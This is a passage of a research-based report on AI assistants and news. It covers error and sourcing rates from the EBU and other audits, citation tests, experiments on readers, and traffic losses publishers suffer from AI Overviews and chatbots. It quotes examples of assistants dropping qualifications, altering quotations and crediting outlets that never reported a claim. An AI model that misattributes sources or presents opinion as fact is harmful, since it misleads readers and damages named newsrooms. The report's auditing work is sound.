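They judged each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added a judgement that the cited broadcaster had not made. They rated an inaccuracy "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader, and put minor slips in a separate category. An answer with no link to a specific page automatically counted as having a significant sourcing problem.

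By that standard, 45% of the answers to the 30 shared questions had at least one significant problem. About 31% had serious sourcing problems, 20% had serious accuracy problems and 14% lacked context readers needed. The assistants differed far more in sourcing than in accuracy.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual errors, quotations aside | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
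| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini raises the overall figure a good deal, since the other three together had significant problems in 34% of answers. Gemini made the fewest serious factual errors, but it often failed to credit sources properly. In 42% of its answers it linked to no specific page, and in 54% it attributed something to a source incorrectly or in a way nobody could verify.

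The EBU suspects that its prompts contributed to this. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and Gemini often seems to have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its reporting. Few ordinary users write such instructions, so the 31% for sourcing may well be higher than the rate they would encounter. The 20% for accuracy seems more reliable, because all four assistants fell between 18% and 22% once misquotations are included.

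### How far to trust the raters, and the improvement

The journalists had reason to be strict, because they worked for the organisations whose reporting was at issue and the EBU campaigns for more control over how AI companies use that reporting. For example, many readers wouldn't have noticed when ChatGPT called some climate measures "positive", but a Dutch team objected because other people might think the measures inadequate or harmful.

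Each broadcaster's project team checked that there was evidence for every significant fault, and the organisers checked again. Even so, the share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Language probably explains part of that gap, and the EBU accepts that differences in how strictly answers were judged probably explain part too. Nobody applied the same test to summaries written by people, such as the agency's six paragraphs on the Millbrook bridge, so we can't tell from the 45% figure whether answer engines distort the news more than a hurried sub-editor does.

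The BBC had run a smaller test of the same four assistants in December 2024 and found significant problems in 51% of answers. In its part of the 2025 study, it found them in 37%. The assistants did improve, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the tests differed in two ways. The first used paid versions of three of the assistants, while the second used only free ones, which would tend to hide improvement. But the questions for the second had to be settled further in advance, so it probably included fewer breaking stories, on which assistants do worst, and this would tend to exaggerate improvement. Serious accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, a change that could be due to chance in samples of 362 and 237 answers. Confusion of opinion with fact fell much more clearly, from 12% to 3%.

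### How a shorter version misleads

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists the faults with examples, a few of which show how a summary of a sound report can still go wrong.

An answer can misrepresent its source by leaving out a qualification. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, climate change had intensified 25. Both numbers were in the source, but the answer omitted that researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the events. Climate change had therefore intensified 86% of the events studied, while the answer implied 11%.

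An answer can also present an opinion as fact by leaving out whose opinion it is. Copilot told Czech Radio that NATO membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history". The words came from an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra, whom the answer didn't name. The Millbrook answer similarly repeated the council's phrase "essential maintenance" without attributing it.

Assistants also present outdated information as current. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot replied that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006, which was presumably right at the time. Three assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and one of them, Copilot, gave the date he died in the same answer.

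Some answers merge separate events. Responding to a question from the German broadcaster ZDF, Copilot implied that Elon Musk had left his post as an adviser to President Trump because of the argument over whether he had made a Nazi salute. Finland's Yle noticed that assistants often combine articles published at different times, which makes this kind of error likely in any story that develops over weeks.

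The last fault is altering quotations. During a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, the union leader Sharon Graham said her members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts". Perplexity quoted her as saying "drastic pay reductions". The meaning is similar, but readers expect the speaker's exact words inside quotation marks, and the change lost the anger conveyed by "savage". Of the 1,053 answers that quoted somebody, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least.

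Readers would struggle to catch most of this. Journalists reported that checking a single answer could take hours. The assistants gave few warnings and refused only 17 of the study's 3,113 questions. A BBC journalist complained that the systems fill gaps with explanation when a good reporter would admit that nobody knows yet.

Copilot gave the shortest answers and most often left out needed context. Sweden's SVT thought the brevity explained the omissions, but that is harder to establish. *Answer Bubbles* also offers some evidence on caution, though from general searches rather than news. Tentative words such as "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text when GPT-4o-mini answered from memory, 1.5% when it searched the web, and 1.0% in AI Overviews.

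Those percentages partly reflect the length of the answers, so they may overstate how much doubt searching removes. GPT-4o-mini used about two tentative words per answer both from memory, when its answers averaged 87 words, and with search, when they averaged 140. Only the overviews, which averaged 83 words, used fewer, at about one. A system that has just looked something up may also have less to be unsure about. The comparison is between AI answers, so it can't show whether the overviews left out doubts that their sources had expressed.

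### Tests of newer systems

The companies have since replaced the models that the journalists tested, including GPT-4o, which ChatGPT was using at the time. When the EBU (2025) published the results, it said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on the October 2025 figures in July 2026.

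Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the closest thing to a follow-up. Fact-checkers at the British charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main piece of misinformation on the sensitive topics. The failures resembled those the EBU's journalists found. Chatbots gave old figures as current, and several described a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. With only 22 questions, the test is better evidence that these faults persist than of how common they are.

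Chatbots did better in a test on propaganda. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions built on foreign falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. In one example from *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv. Russia had shelled it, and accounts aligned with the Kremlin had blamed Ukraine. Every chatbot caught the falsehood.

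Neither organisation had an obvious reason to make chatbots look good. NPR took part in the EBU study, and Aspen Digital notes that NewsGuard has launched its own news chatbot. The result is also encouraging for the Millbrook resident who asks why the council "covered up" the cracks, since her question also assumes a claim. But a famous falsehood that fact-checkers have already covered is much easier to correct than a rumour about one town's council.

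*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports favourable results for a different product, web browsers with a built-in assistant that summarises news. Summarising a page the reader has open is easier than answering a question from several pages, because the assistant doesn't have to choose or combine sources. Together, the newer tests suggest that answers have improved since 2025, but they don't give a current error rate to replace the 45%, which was measured on models that have since been retired.

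### Credit for things a newsroom never reported

Making answers more accurate wouldn't by itself make them credit their sources better. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) points out that a model can be accurate overall and still rarely credit the original reporting that established the facts. Gemini's results in the EBU study show how large the gap between accuracy and attribution can be.

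AI answers can also credit a newsroom falsely, which may be worse for it than no credit. When CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, asked Gemini how the Los Angeles fires had started, the answer gave causes "according to CBC News", but none of its five links went to CBC. Gemini's answer to SVT listed SVT itself among the critics of Hungary's leader, Viktor Orbán, which is a serious claim to make about a broadcaster with a duty of impartiality. Perplexity found nothing about a Nazi salute by Musk on the site of Georgia's public broadcaster, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one.

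Among answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's reporting, 15% misrepresented it with a significant inaccuracy. In a separate BBC survey that the EBU cites, 42% of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. Survey answers don't always predict behavior, but the figure suggests that being named in an inaccurate answer could harm the *Courier*.

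AI answers sometimes credit an intermediary instead of the outlet that did the reporting. Radio-Canada found that 58% of the 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers to its questions were Wikipedia, whose articles on current events rely heavily on news reports. A reader who follows one of those links has to follow another from the Wikipedia article to reach the original reporting.

### Links without names

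The best-known early test of whether chatbots credit their sources is the Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, from March 2025. Its researchers gave eight chatbots excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace. More than 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong. Perplexity failed on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. Those systems have since been replaced, but the test showed that chatbots in early 2025 often couldn't identify a source even when given its exact words.

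A year later, Aengus Bridgman and Taylor Owen of McGill University ran two tests of what models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI do when nobody asks them about sources (*AI News Audit*, 2026). In the first, they switched off web search and asked the models about 2,267 Canadian news stories published since January 2024, a third of them in French. Stories published after a model's training data ended, according to its company, served as a control. If a model knew the earlier stories but not the later ones, it had presumably learned the earlier ones in training.

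The models showed at least partial knowledge in 74% of answers about the earlier stories. Of those answers, 92% gave no source, not even a vague mention of Canadian media.

The 74% is less reliable than it sounds. OpenAI's cheaper model gave answers that seemed to show knowledge of 89% of the earlier stories, but also of 72% of the later ones, which could not have been in its training data. The questions often revealed part of the story, and the model made up the rest. Asked about Calgary's water crisis of June 2024, which began when a water main broke, it described flash floods. Still, accurate answers became much rarer for stories after the cutoff dates, so the models' training data clearly included Canadian news. Bridgman and Owen acknowledge that they can't tell how much came from newspapers and how much from news agencies, Wikipedia or other public text.

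It would also be unfair to make much of the 92%, because a model that had to name a source for something it learned in training would often be guessing. Gemini's invented credits to CBC show how unreliable such guesses can be.

A system that searches doesn't have that excuse, because it has just fetched the pages. For the second test, Bridgman and Owen chose 140 articles from February 2026, 20 from each of seven Canadian outlets, and asked about their subjects with web search on. When the question didn't mention an outlet or ask for sources, 52% of answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text.

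Gemini and ChatGPT differed in how they credited news sources. Gemini linked to a Canadian news site in 69% of answers and named a Canadian source in 2%. ChatGPT linked to one in 29% and named one in 54%. A publisher would benefit more from Gemini's approach if it wants visits, and from ChatGPT's if it wants readers to know its name.

The outlet whose article had prompted the question was named least often, in 1% to 16% of answers, depending on the model. Leaving it out isn't always a failure, since another outlet may have reported the same events independently. But in one case, which closely resembles Millbrook, the paywalled *Toronto Star* reported on a cancelled condominium project at a shopping mall. When Bridgman and Owen asked the consumer version of Claude about it, Claude found facts from the *Star*'s reporting and credited them to *Toronto Life*, a free secondary source. Paywalls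 made little difference to what the answers contained. The models covered at least some of an article's distinctive findings for 64% of paywalled articles and 70% of free ones.

### Whether the missing name is a design choice

Bridgman and Owen call the gap between linking to an outlet and naming it "a design choice". They argue that since the models name outlets more often when asked, their makers could have them do so by default. When a question named the outlet and also asked for citations, Grok named the outlet in 74% of answers, ChatGPT in 86%, Gemini in 95% and Claude in 97%.

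The conclusion is more convincing than those percentages. A question about "the *Toronto Star*'s recent reporting" already includes the outlet's name, so the model only has to repeat it. That is much easier than working out, from several pages about a cancelled project, which newsroom found the story. The Tow Center's results suggest that chatbots were bad at the harder task a year earlier.

An answer that links to a page already contains the page's address, so the company could print the outlet's name beside the claim with almost no effort. Leaving the name out is a choice, which a rule on attribution could change. To credit the outlet that originally reported the Millbrook story, the engine would also have to find the credit to the *Courier* in the fourth paragraph of the agency's story and carry it over. A current language model seems well able to do that when the credit is there to read.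 But when a rewrite omits the credit, as French news sites usually did in the study by Cagé and colleagues, the engine has none to pass on.

Bridgman and Owen list many limits in their study. They used the companies' cheaper models through a programming interface, not the products people normally see, and they didn't test AI Overviews. The stories in the first test were the most prominent national ones, so the results may not hold for local news. They used AI models to judge most of the answers and checked 100 of those judgements by hand. Claude, one of the systems they tested, was also the main AI tool they used to carry out the study.

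They also compared the cheaper models with more powerful ones on a sample of 407 answers, but they contradict themselves on whether the two groups linked to Canadian sites at different rates. They say consumer products give equal or worse credit, but their own spot check found more favorable results. In five questions with search switched on, the consumer version of ChatGPT cited Canadian outlets effectively, and Claude's gave the strongest Canadian citations of any version they tried. Five questions are too few to overturn a result based on 560 answers, but they are a reason to treat the 28% as a finding about the underlying models rather than a measurement of what Canadians see.

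### What the answers do to readers

A misleading summary matters most if people believe it. In the BBC survey, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries. Experiments can show more than surveys, but most of the relevant ones test something similar to AI news summaries rather than actual ones.

*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports two experiments in which a language model rewrote partisan news to make it less biased, and readers from the other political side judged the result. The rewriting could make these readers more receptive, but not when the model only replaced emotive words with milder ones, which had no detectable effect on conservative readers. The researchers conclude that people see bias mainly in how an article frames its argument and much less in its vocabulary. If the same holds for answer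 engines, a calm tone won't make a slanted selection of facts seem fair, and a company that wants people across party lines to trust its answers has to pay attention to which facts they include.

The researchers also asked language models to simulate the readers. These simulated readers reported a much larger drop in perceived bias than the real ones. A company that tested its news summaries on simulated readers could easily believe it had solved the problem when it hadn't.

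AI answers can change people's opinions as well as their perceptions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a US survey experiment in which chatbots' answers influenced people's political attitudes. Participants consulted a chatbot on political topics rather than reading news summaries, but the Millbrook resident who asks whether to repair or replace the bridge is doing something similar.

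The evidence on telling true news from false is less encouraging. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) revisits a 2024 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, who showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to a representative sample of Americans. Some participants also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but it called 20% of the true ones false and was unsure about another 65%, so it confirmed only 15%. Counting "unsure" as wrong, it was right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. DeVerna and colleagues found that the fact-checks did not improve people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones, and that people believed true headlines less when the model had wrongly called them false.

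Current models are far better than ChatGPT 3.5, so the experiment's error rates are out of date. But it still shows why results from tests like NPR's, which use only false stories, should be read with caution. A chatbot that doubted everything would score perfectly on such a test but would be no use to someone who wanted to know whether the *Courier*'s report about the cracks was true.

Even good help from an AI system may weaken people's own ability to judge news. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real or fake and discussing their judgements with an AI system. They did 21% better on average with its help, but when they judged new items alone in the fourth week, they did 15.3% worse than at the start. The sample is small, and the participants discussed individual items with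 the system, which is more than most people do with a news summary. But if the decline is real, the third of chatbot news users who ask whether a source is reliable may be getting good answers now while losing some of their ability to judge reliability on their own.

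## Whether AI answers take readers away from publishers

An accurate answer that names and links to the *Courier* can still lose the paper a visit. Suppose 100 people in Millbrook would have opened the bridge story after an ordinary search, but 40 of them stop once an answer engine gives them the main facts. Economists call this substitution, because the answer replaces the visit. The same answer can also bring discovery, when people who had never heard of the *Courier* or wouldn't have looked for the story follow the link. If 50 of them do, the paper gains ten visits overall, but if only five do, it loses 35.

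Theory alone can't determine which effect is larger. That depends on how many people of each kind there are, how much of what they wanted is already in the answer, and how often people search. A tool that makes searching easier might lead to more searches, which could make up for fewer clicks on each. Publishers and technology companies had the same argument about news aggregators long before chatbots existed, and research from that time mostly contradicted the publishers.

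### When stories disappeared from Google News

Google News lists other organisations' headlines with short extracts and links. In December 2009, while Google and the Associated Press were negotiating a new contract, Google stopped posting new AP stories there for about seven weeks, while Yahoo! News continued to carry them. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Content Aggregation by Platforms*, compared where users of each service went next. After the AP stories were gone, the number of Google News users who continued to a news site fell by 28% relative to Yahoo! News users. Chiou and Tucker estimated the loss at roughly 110 million visits a month to American news sites. Most of the lost visits were to sites with local news and sites with a national reputation for quality.

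Google hosted the AP stories on its own pages, so readers could have finished one there and left. Instead, some who read the AP's short version of a story about, say, Michigan's economy seem to have gone on to the Detroit papers for a longer one. That helps Google's side of today's argument, but Chiou and Tucker counted only visits that followed a visit to an aggregator. They would have missed anyone who had stopped opening a newspaper's home page because Google News was enough.

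Google closed Google News in Spain on December 16, 2014, because a new law made aggregators pay publishers, and the closure allowed a fuller count of the service's effect on news reading. *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (Athey, Mobius and Pal, 2021) drew on browsing records from Spaniards who used Microsoft products. It paired each of 2,317 Google News users with a non-user who read similar amounts and kinds of news after the closure, when neither had the service. If the two had the same tastes, any difference in their reading before the closure came from Google News. The method would fail if Google News had left its users with lasting habits, but the two groups read almost the same amount from the first weeks after it closed.

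Before the closure, the Google News users read about 20% more news pages in total, and about 10% more on publishers' own sites. *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2020) studied the same event with a different method and found that daily visits to Spanish news outlets fell by 8% to 14%. The agreement is useful because Microsoft's users accounted for less than half of news reading on computers in Spain.

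The average hides a large difference between publishers. Athey and colleagues' estimates of what Google News added or took away were as follows.

| | All pages | Articles | Home pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 largest outlets | No clear change | +20% | −14% |
| Smaller outlets | +26% | +45% | No clear change |

The largest outlets kept their total traffic but lost visits to their home pages, which earned a large share of their advertising revenue. A big newspaper could therefore lose money to Google News without losing readers. A small paper like the *Courier* gained, because people who would never have typed in its address could come across its articles. After the closure, readers cut back most on breaking news, serious news (as opposed to sport and celebrities), and subjects their favourite outlets hardly covered.

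Athey and colleagues don't claim that the gain for small outlets was good for journalism. It was good if those outlets did their own reporting, but if they mostly rewrote other outlets' stories, as many of the French sites in Cagé and colleagues' study did, Google News was shifting the reward away from whoever found the story.

### Why a headline is different from an answer

A reader who sees the headline "Council sat on bridge report for five months" on a news aggregator has to click to learn what the inspectors found. The aggregator's list is of little use unless the linked stories are worth reading. A company that runs an answer engine instead tries to write an answer that leaves the reader nothing more to look up. The AP's short stories were somewhere in between, since they were complete but often had a longer local version.

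The aggregator studies show that aggregators can bring publishers more readers than they take away, and that small publishers have the most to gain from being discovered this way. The studies don't establish whether this holds when a service supplies the content as well as the link.

### An experiment on real searches

The best evidence on AI Overviews comes from an experiment in people's own browsers. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) paid 1,065 Americans to install a Chrome extension and keep it for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension recorded their searches and clicks. For 396 people, chosen at random, it changed nothing. For another 374, it removed every overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. The remaining 295 got Google's conversational AI Mode whenever they searched. More than 95% of people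 in the first two groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

Because chance decided who saw overviews, the overviews very likely caused any difference in clicks between the first two groups. This table counts only clicks to outside websites and excludes clicks on advertisements.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, where Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
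| Share of those searches with no click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, where Google produced none | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Clicks per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

The 38% reduction that people quote comes from the first row, where 0.38 is 38% less than 0.61. The third row is a check, because the extension had nothing to hide on those searches, and the two groups behaved almost alike. Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches, so the loss across all searches, shown in the last row, was smaller, at about 19%. It is therefore wrong to say that overviews reduce websites' Google traffic by 38%, since that figure applies only to searches with an overview.

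Overviews might still help websites if they led people to search more. Agarwal and Sen found no clear difference in the number of searches, though the estimate was too rough to rule out a modest one. Over the two weeks, people who saw overviews made about 16 clicks each to outside websites from searches that triggered an overview, compared with about 23.5 for people whose overviews were hidden. Any extra searching therefore didn't make up the difference, though two weeks is too short to detect a slow change in habits.

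Nearly all of the loss came from searches where the overview was at the top of the page, as it was more than 80% of the time. When it was further down, it made no measurable difference. But Google chooses where to put the overview, and it may put it lower for searches where people were going to click anyway, so moving it down might not give publishers their visits back. The site in first place lost the most, getting 0.12 clicks per search with an overview on top instead of 0.23, or about half. If the *Courier* ranks first for the question about the bridge, it has more to lose than a site in sixth place.

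The results also weaken the case that overviews benefit readers. At the end, the two groups gave nearly identical ratings for satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it. Overviews may well save people a few seconds without their noticing, which a five-point scale wouldn't detect. But if the benefit were large, removing overviews for two weeks should have had some visible effect, and hardly anyone noticed they were gone. Clicks on advertisements didn't change either, although they were too rare to measure well. That fits Xu and colleagues' suspicion that Google can keep its advertising income while publishers lose visits.

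The AI Mode group clicked even less, at 0.36 times per search, and 70% of their searches ended without a click. Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, which should have raised the number of clicks per search. They treat these results as exploratory because many people in this group removed the extension or found a way around it. Those who stayed were less satisfied than the other two groups, and those who left were presumably even less satisfied.

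The experiment's participants were paid volunteers on desktop computers, and people may behave differently on phones. Its main weakness here is that it covers every kind of website, and the 38% applies less often to news than to other subjects. The Reuters Institute notes that Google turns overviews off for some news searches, especially about breaking events, and shows a row of publishers' own stories instead. Google does allow overviews for questions about the background to those events, so newspapers are more likely to lose readers for their explainers than for their scoops. The low rates that Grossman and colleagues found for trending searches are consistent with this.

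### A smaller loss at Wikipedia

Wikipedia publishes traffic figures for each article, so researchers can follow the effect of overviews over months, although it isn't a news publisher. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used the timing of Google's rollout, which reached everyone in the United States in May 2024 and most other countries later. English Wikipedia has many American readers and the other editions have few, so if overviews reduce visits, traffic to English articles should fall relative to traffic to the same articles in other languages.

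An estimate published in February 2026 put the fall at about 15%, based on total page views and a comparison with the Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese editions. The revised estimate that replaces it counts only visits from search engines and uses the German and French editions, with about half a million articles in each comparison. It shows a fall of 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month.

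The revision shows how much the estimate depends on the comparison. A separate test against the Japanese edition, over a shorter period, still gives 16.5%. The newer estimates are secure only if the English edition didn't drift away from the other two for an unrelated reason. Such a drift would put the result in doubt even if it were only half the size of the largest one before the launch. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size is much less certain than two decimal places suggest.

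The 5% loss at Wikipedia is consistent with the 38% loss in the experiment, because the 38% applies only when an overview appears, while the 5% is an average over all searches that lead to English Wikipedia, including those made in other countries and those with no overview. The two figures would match if about one in seven of those searches showed an overview, which is plausible for a period that began with the launch. Wikipedia is also among the sources that AI summaries cite most often, but the visits from those citations didn't make up for the ones it lost.

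### What changes when people start using a chatbot

Chatbots can reduce visits to publishers' sites. People may click fewer links in a chatbot's answer than they would on a page of search results, and they may stop using search engines.

In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) followed 2,041 Americans who started using a chatbot between December 2022 and December 2023 and compared them with people who started later. The adopters' behavior changed little at first, but from about the twentieth week they made 21.7% fewer searches than before. They also requested 26% fewer pages from sites outside the 500 busiest, while the busiest sites had no measurable loss. This is the reverse of the Spanish result, in which small outlets had gained the most from Google News.

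The 26% figure can't be applied to local papers, because Padilla and colleagues left news sites out of it. They expected chatbots to have no effect on news, since chatbots at the time mostly couldn't fetch current pages, so they used visits to news, email and shopping sites to measure how active each person was online. They found no significant change in that combined measure, but the estimate was so imprecise that even a very large fall would have been consistent with it, and news made up only about a tenth of the total. The study shows that chatbots displaced searches, but it provides hardly any evidence on whether they displaced newspapers.

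*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) studied American desktop users from October 2024 to July 2025, as OpenAI was adding search to ChatGPT. Users visited an outside site after 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google searches. Over the ten months, 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT never clicked through to another site, compared with 9.6% of households that used Google.

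These percentages aren't directly comparable. A ChatGPT session may contain a dozen questions, which should make at least one click more likely, but it may also be spent on a task like drafting a birthday speech, which wouldn't have led to a website visit anyway. Shi and colleagues couldn't see what people typed, but when they compared sessions that took place amid similar browsing, the gap stayed about as wide. The monthly rate for ChatGPT also rose from about 2.6% to a peak of 6.7%, so link-clicking was growing, though from a very low base.

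The visits that ChatGPT did send went disproportionately to reference works, software tools and academic sites. Sites that rely on advertising received a share of ChatGPT's visits that was 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of Google's. That category includes many newspapers, but also social media and other kinds of site, so the gap is a bad sign for newspapers but does not measure their losses.

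Shi and colleagues also measured searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo. Among 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly, these searches rose for about a month and then fell, and in weeks 20 to 30 they were down by about 39% of their earlier average. But people choose when to start using a chatbot, and a new job or a thesis that leads someone to start may also change how they search. A second test mostly avoids this problem. On February 5, 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search to people without an account. Compared with users of Google's Gemini, those who gained access used ChatGPT more, but their conventional searches didn't change detectably overall. Only households that had searched relatively little before cut back, by 3.7 searches a week, or 36%. The 39% fall may therefore overstate the effect of chatbot search itself.

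The use of AI search has grown a great deal since these data end. Shi and colleagues cite a November 2026 report in which OpenAI put ChatGPT's search volume at a fifth of Google's, counting only requests that set off a web search. If these requests lead to clicks far less often than Google searches do, websites lose visits, on average, each time a search moves from Google to ChatGPT.

Counting clicks may understate what publishers gain from AI answers. A person who sees the *Courier* named in an answer might type in its address a week later, and no record would connect the visit to the answer. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) suggests the loss of this kind of exposure as one reason total traffic fell at publishers that blocked AI crawlers. But publishers get this exposure only when an answer names them, and Bridgman and Owen found that answers often don't.

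### The survey figure that people misread

In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through to news sources from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. These are percentages of respondents, not of each service's users, so we can't conclude from them that 4% of chatbot users click through, or that chatbots are about five times worse than search at sending readers to publishers.

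The figures are shares of everyone surveyed, including people who never use chatbots for news. Only 9% of respondents in those markets use chatbots for news, and 4% say they often click through, so about 44% of users say they often click through (4 divided by 9). Both percentages are rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 53%. The Reuters Institute explains that the 4% is low mainly because few people get news from chatbots.

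The corrected figure also needs caution because it relies on what people say they do. It seems inconsistent with the 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions in the browsing records, but the survey covers the usual habits of people who use chatbots for news, while the records cover all uses of ChatGPT. Among survey respondents who click through, 51% of chatbot users do so because they want more detail, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users. This suggests that chatbots leave slightly less to find out, and so may replace some reading of the source.

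### What publishers and Google report

Publishers themselves often report larger losses. *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises several figures from a column in The Verge. DMG Media, the owner of the *Daily Mail*, told Britain's competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% in 2025 and blamed AI Overviews. Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body, reported that 19 of its members had lost between 1% and 25% of their Google traffic in May and June 2025. Google search supplied 35.5% of the *New York Times*'s traffic, down from 44% three years earlier, according to the analytics company Similarweb.

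DMG Media and the trade body want regulators or courts to act against Google, and The Verge's owner, Penske Media, has sued the company. This affects which figures reach the public, though it doesn't make them false. The "as much as 89%" figure is the worst case, and it measures a fall in the click rate, not in visits to the *Daily Mail*. The share of traffic that comes from Google can also fall because other traffic grew. Some of the declines that Abu-Fadel lists began in 2022, two years before Google launched AI Overviews, so something else must have contributed.

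Google replies that overall click volume is "relatively stable", in the words of its head of search, Liz Reid. Another executive, Nick Fox, told the BBC that "the web is thriving". Google has at least as much at stake as the publishers do. Even if the total is stable, newspapers could be losing clicks to forums and video sites. The experiment is fairly strong evidence that the typical overview reduces clicks on the results page where it appears, but the total could still hold steady if people now search more for other reasons.

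### What the loss would mean for one paper

To turn these percentages into money, take an invented example in which the *Courier* would get 200,000 visits a month without overviews, half of them from Google. The result depends heavily on how many of those searches show an overview, so the table uses two rates. Grossman and colleagues found overviews on about 8% of trending searches, and Agarwal and Sen found them on 42% of ordinary ones. The assumed revenue is five cents a visit, a reasonable guess because Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a publisher earns about 0.9 to 3.1 cents in advertising per page view, and some visitors open two pages or eventually subscribe.

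| | Overviews on 8% of searches | Overviews on 42% of searches |
|---|---|---|
| Visits from Google each month | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Of these, from searches with an overview | 8,000 | 42,000 |
| Visits lost, at 38% | 3,040 | 15,960 |
| Share of all the paper's visits | 1.5% | 8.0% |
| Revenue lost in a year | $1,824 | $9,576 |

A paper that people find mostly through breaking news might not notice the loss amid normal yearly variation, while one that people find mostly through background questions loses enough to pay for two investigations like the $4,000 bridge story. The five-cent figure may exaggerate both losses, because a person content with two sentences probably wasn't about to subscribe. But the table leaves out anyone who has moved from Google to a chatbot, and a paper that usually ranks first would lose more than 38%.

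The same method can test the publishers' claim that answer engines make reporting unprofitable. The *Courier* expected $5,000 from the bridge story and would break even if it lost a fifth of that. Suppose half of the story's income depends on readers from Google, and 65% of their searches bring up an overview, about the rate Xu and colleagues found for questions. The loss is then 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.38, or about 12%. The *Courier* still takes in about $4,380, roughly $380 more than the investigation cost.

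In the experiment, people with AI Mode clicked about 44% less often than people who saw no overviews (0.36 against 0.64). That figure is shaky because so many people in the AI Mode group dropped out. If it held and Google switched everyone to AI Mode, the *Courier* would lose about 22% of the story's income and be left with roughly $3,900, less than the story cost.

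## Whether owners, deals and outside pressure shape what is shown

Whether the *Courier* makes a little money on the bridge story or loses some depends partly on a product decision at Google. Google and its competitors make such decisions in private, so it matters who can influence them. Owners, advertisers, governments, propagandists and publishers with contracts all have reasons to want to influence what an answer includes. The evidence that they succeed is much stronger for some than for others.

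### Licensing deals

For *Revealed* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, tested which outlets AI products cite in Britain. It put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google Search, with personalisation switched off, and analysed more than 2,500 links. Google produced an overview for 61 questions. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, adds that the test ran in October and November 2025, that another AI model wrote the questions, and that IPPR counted only links in the text of an answer.

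| Product | Answers citing the BBC | Most-cited outlet | Its share of news links | Could the BBC opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0% | Guardian | 27% | Yes |
| Gemini | 0% | Guardian | 37% | Yes |
| Perplexity | 36% | BBC | 31% | In theory |
| AI Overviews | 52.5% | BBC | 41% | Not without affecting its place in search |

The *Guardian* appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers but made up 27% of links, because one answer can link to several outlets. The *Telegraph* appeared in 4%, GB News in 3%, the *Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none. IPPR said in its headline that ChatGPT draws more on GB News than on the BBC, Britain's most popular and trusted news outlet. That is true, but GB News appeared in only three answers and the BBC in none.

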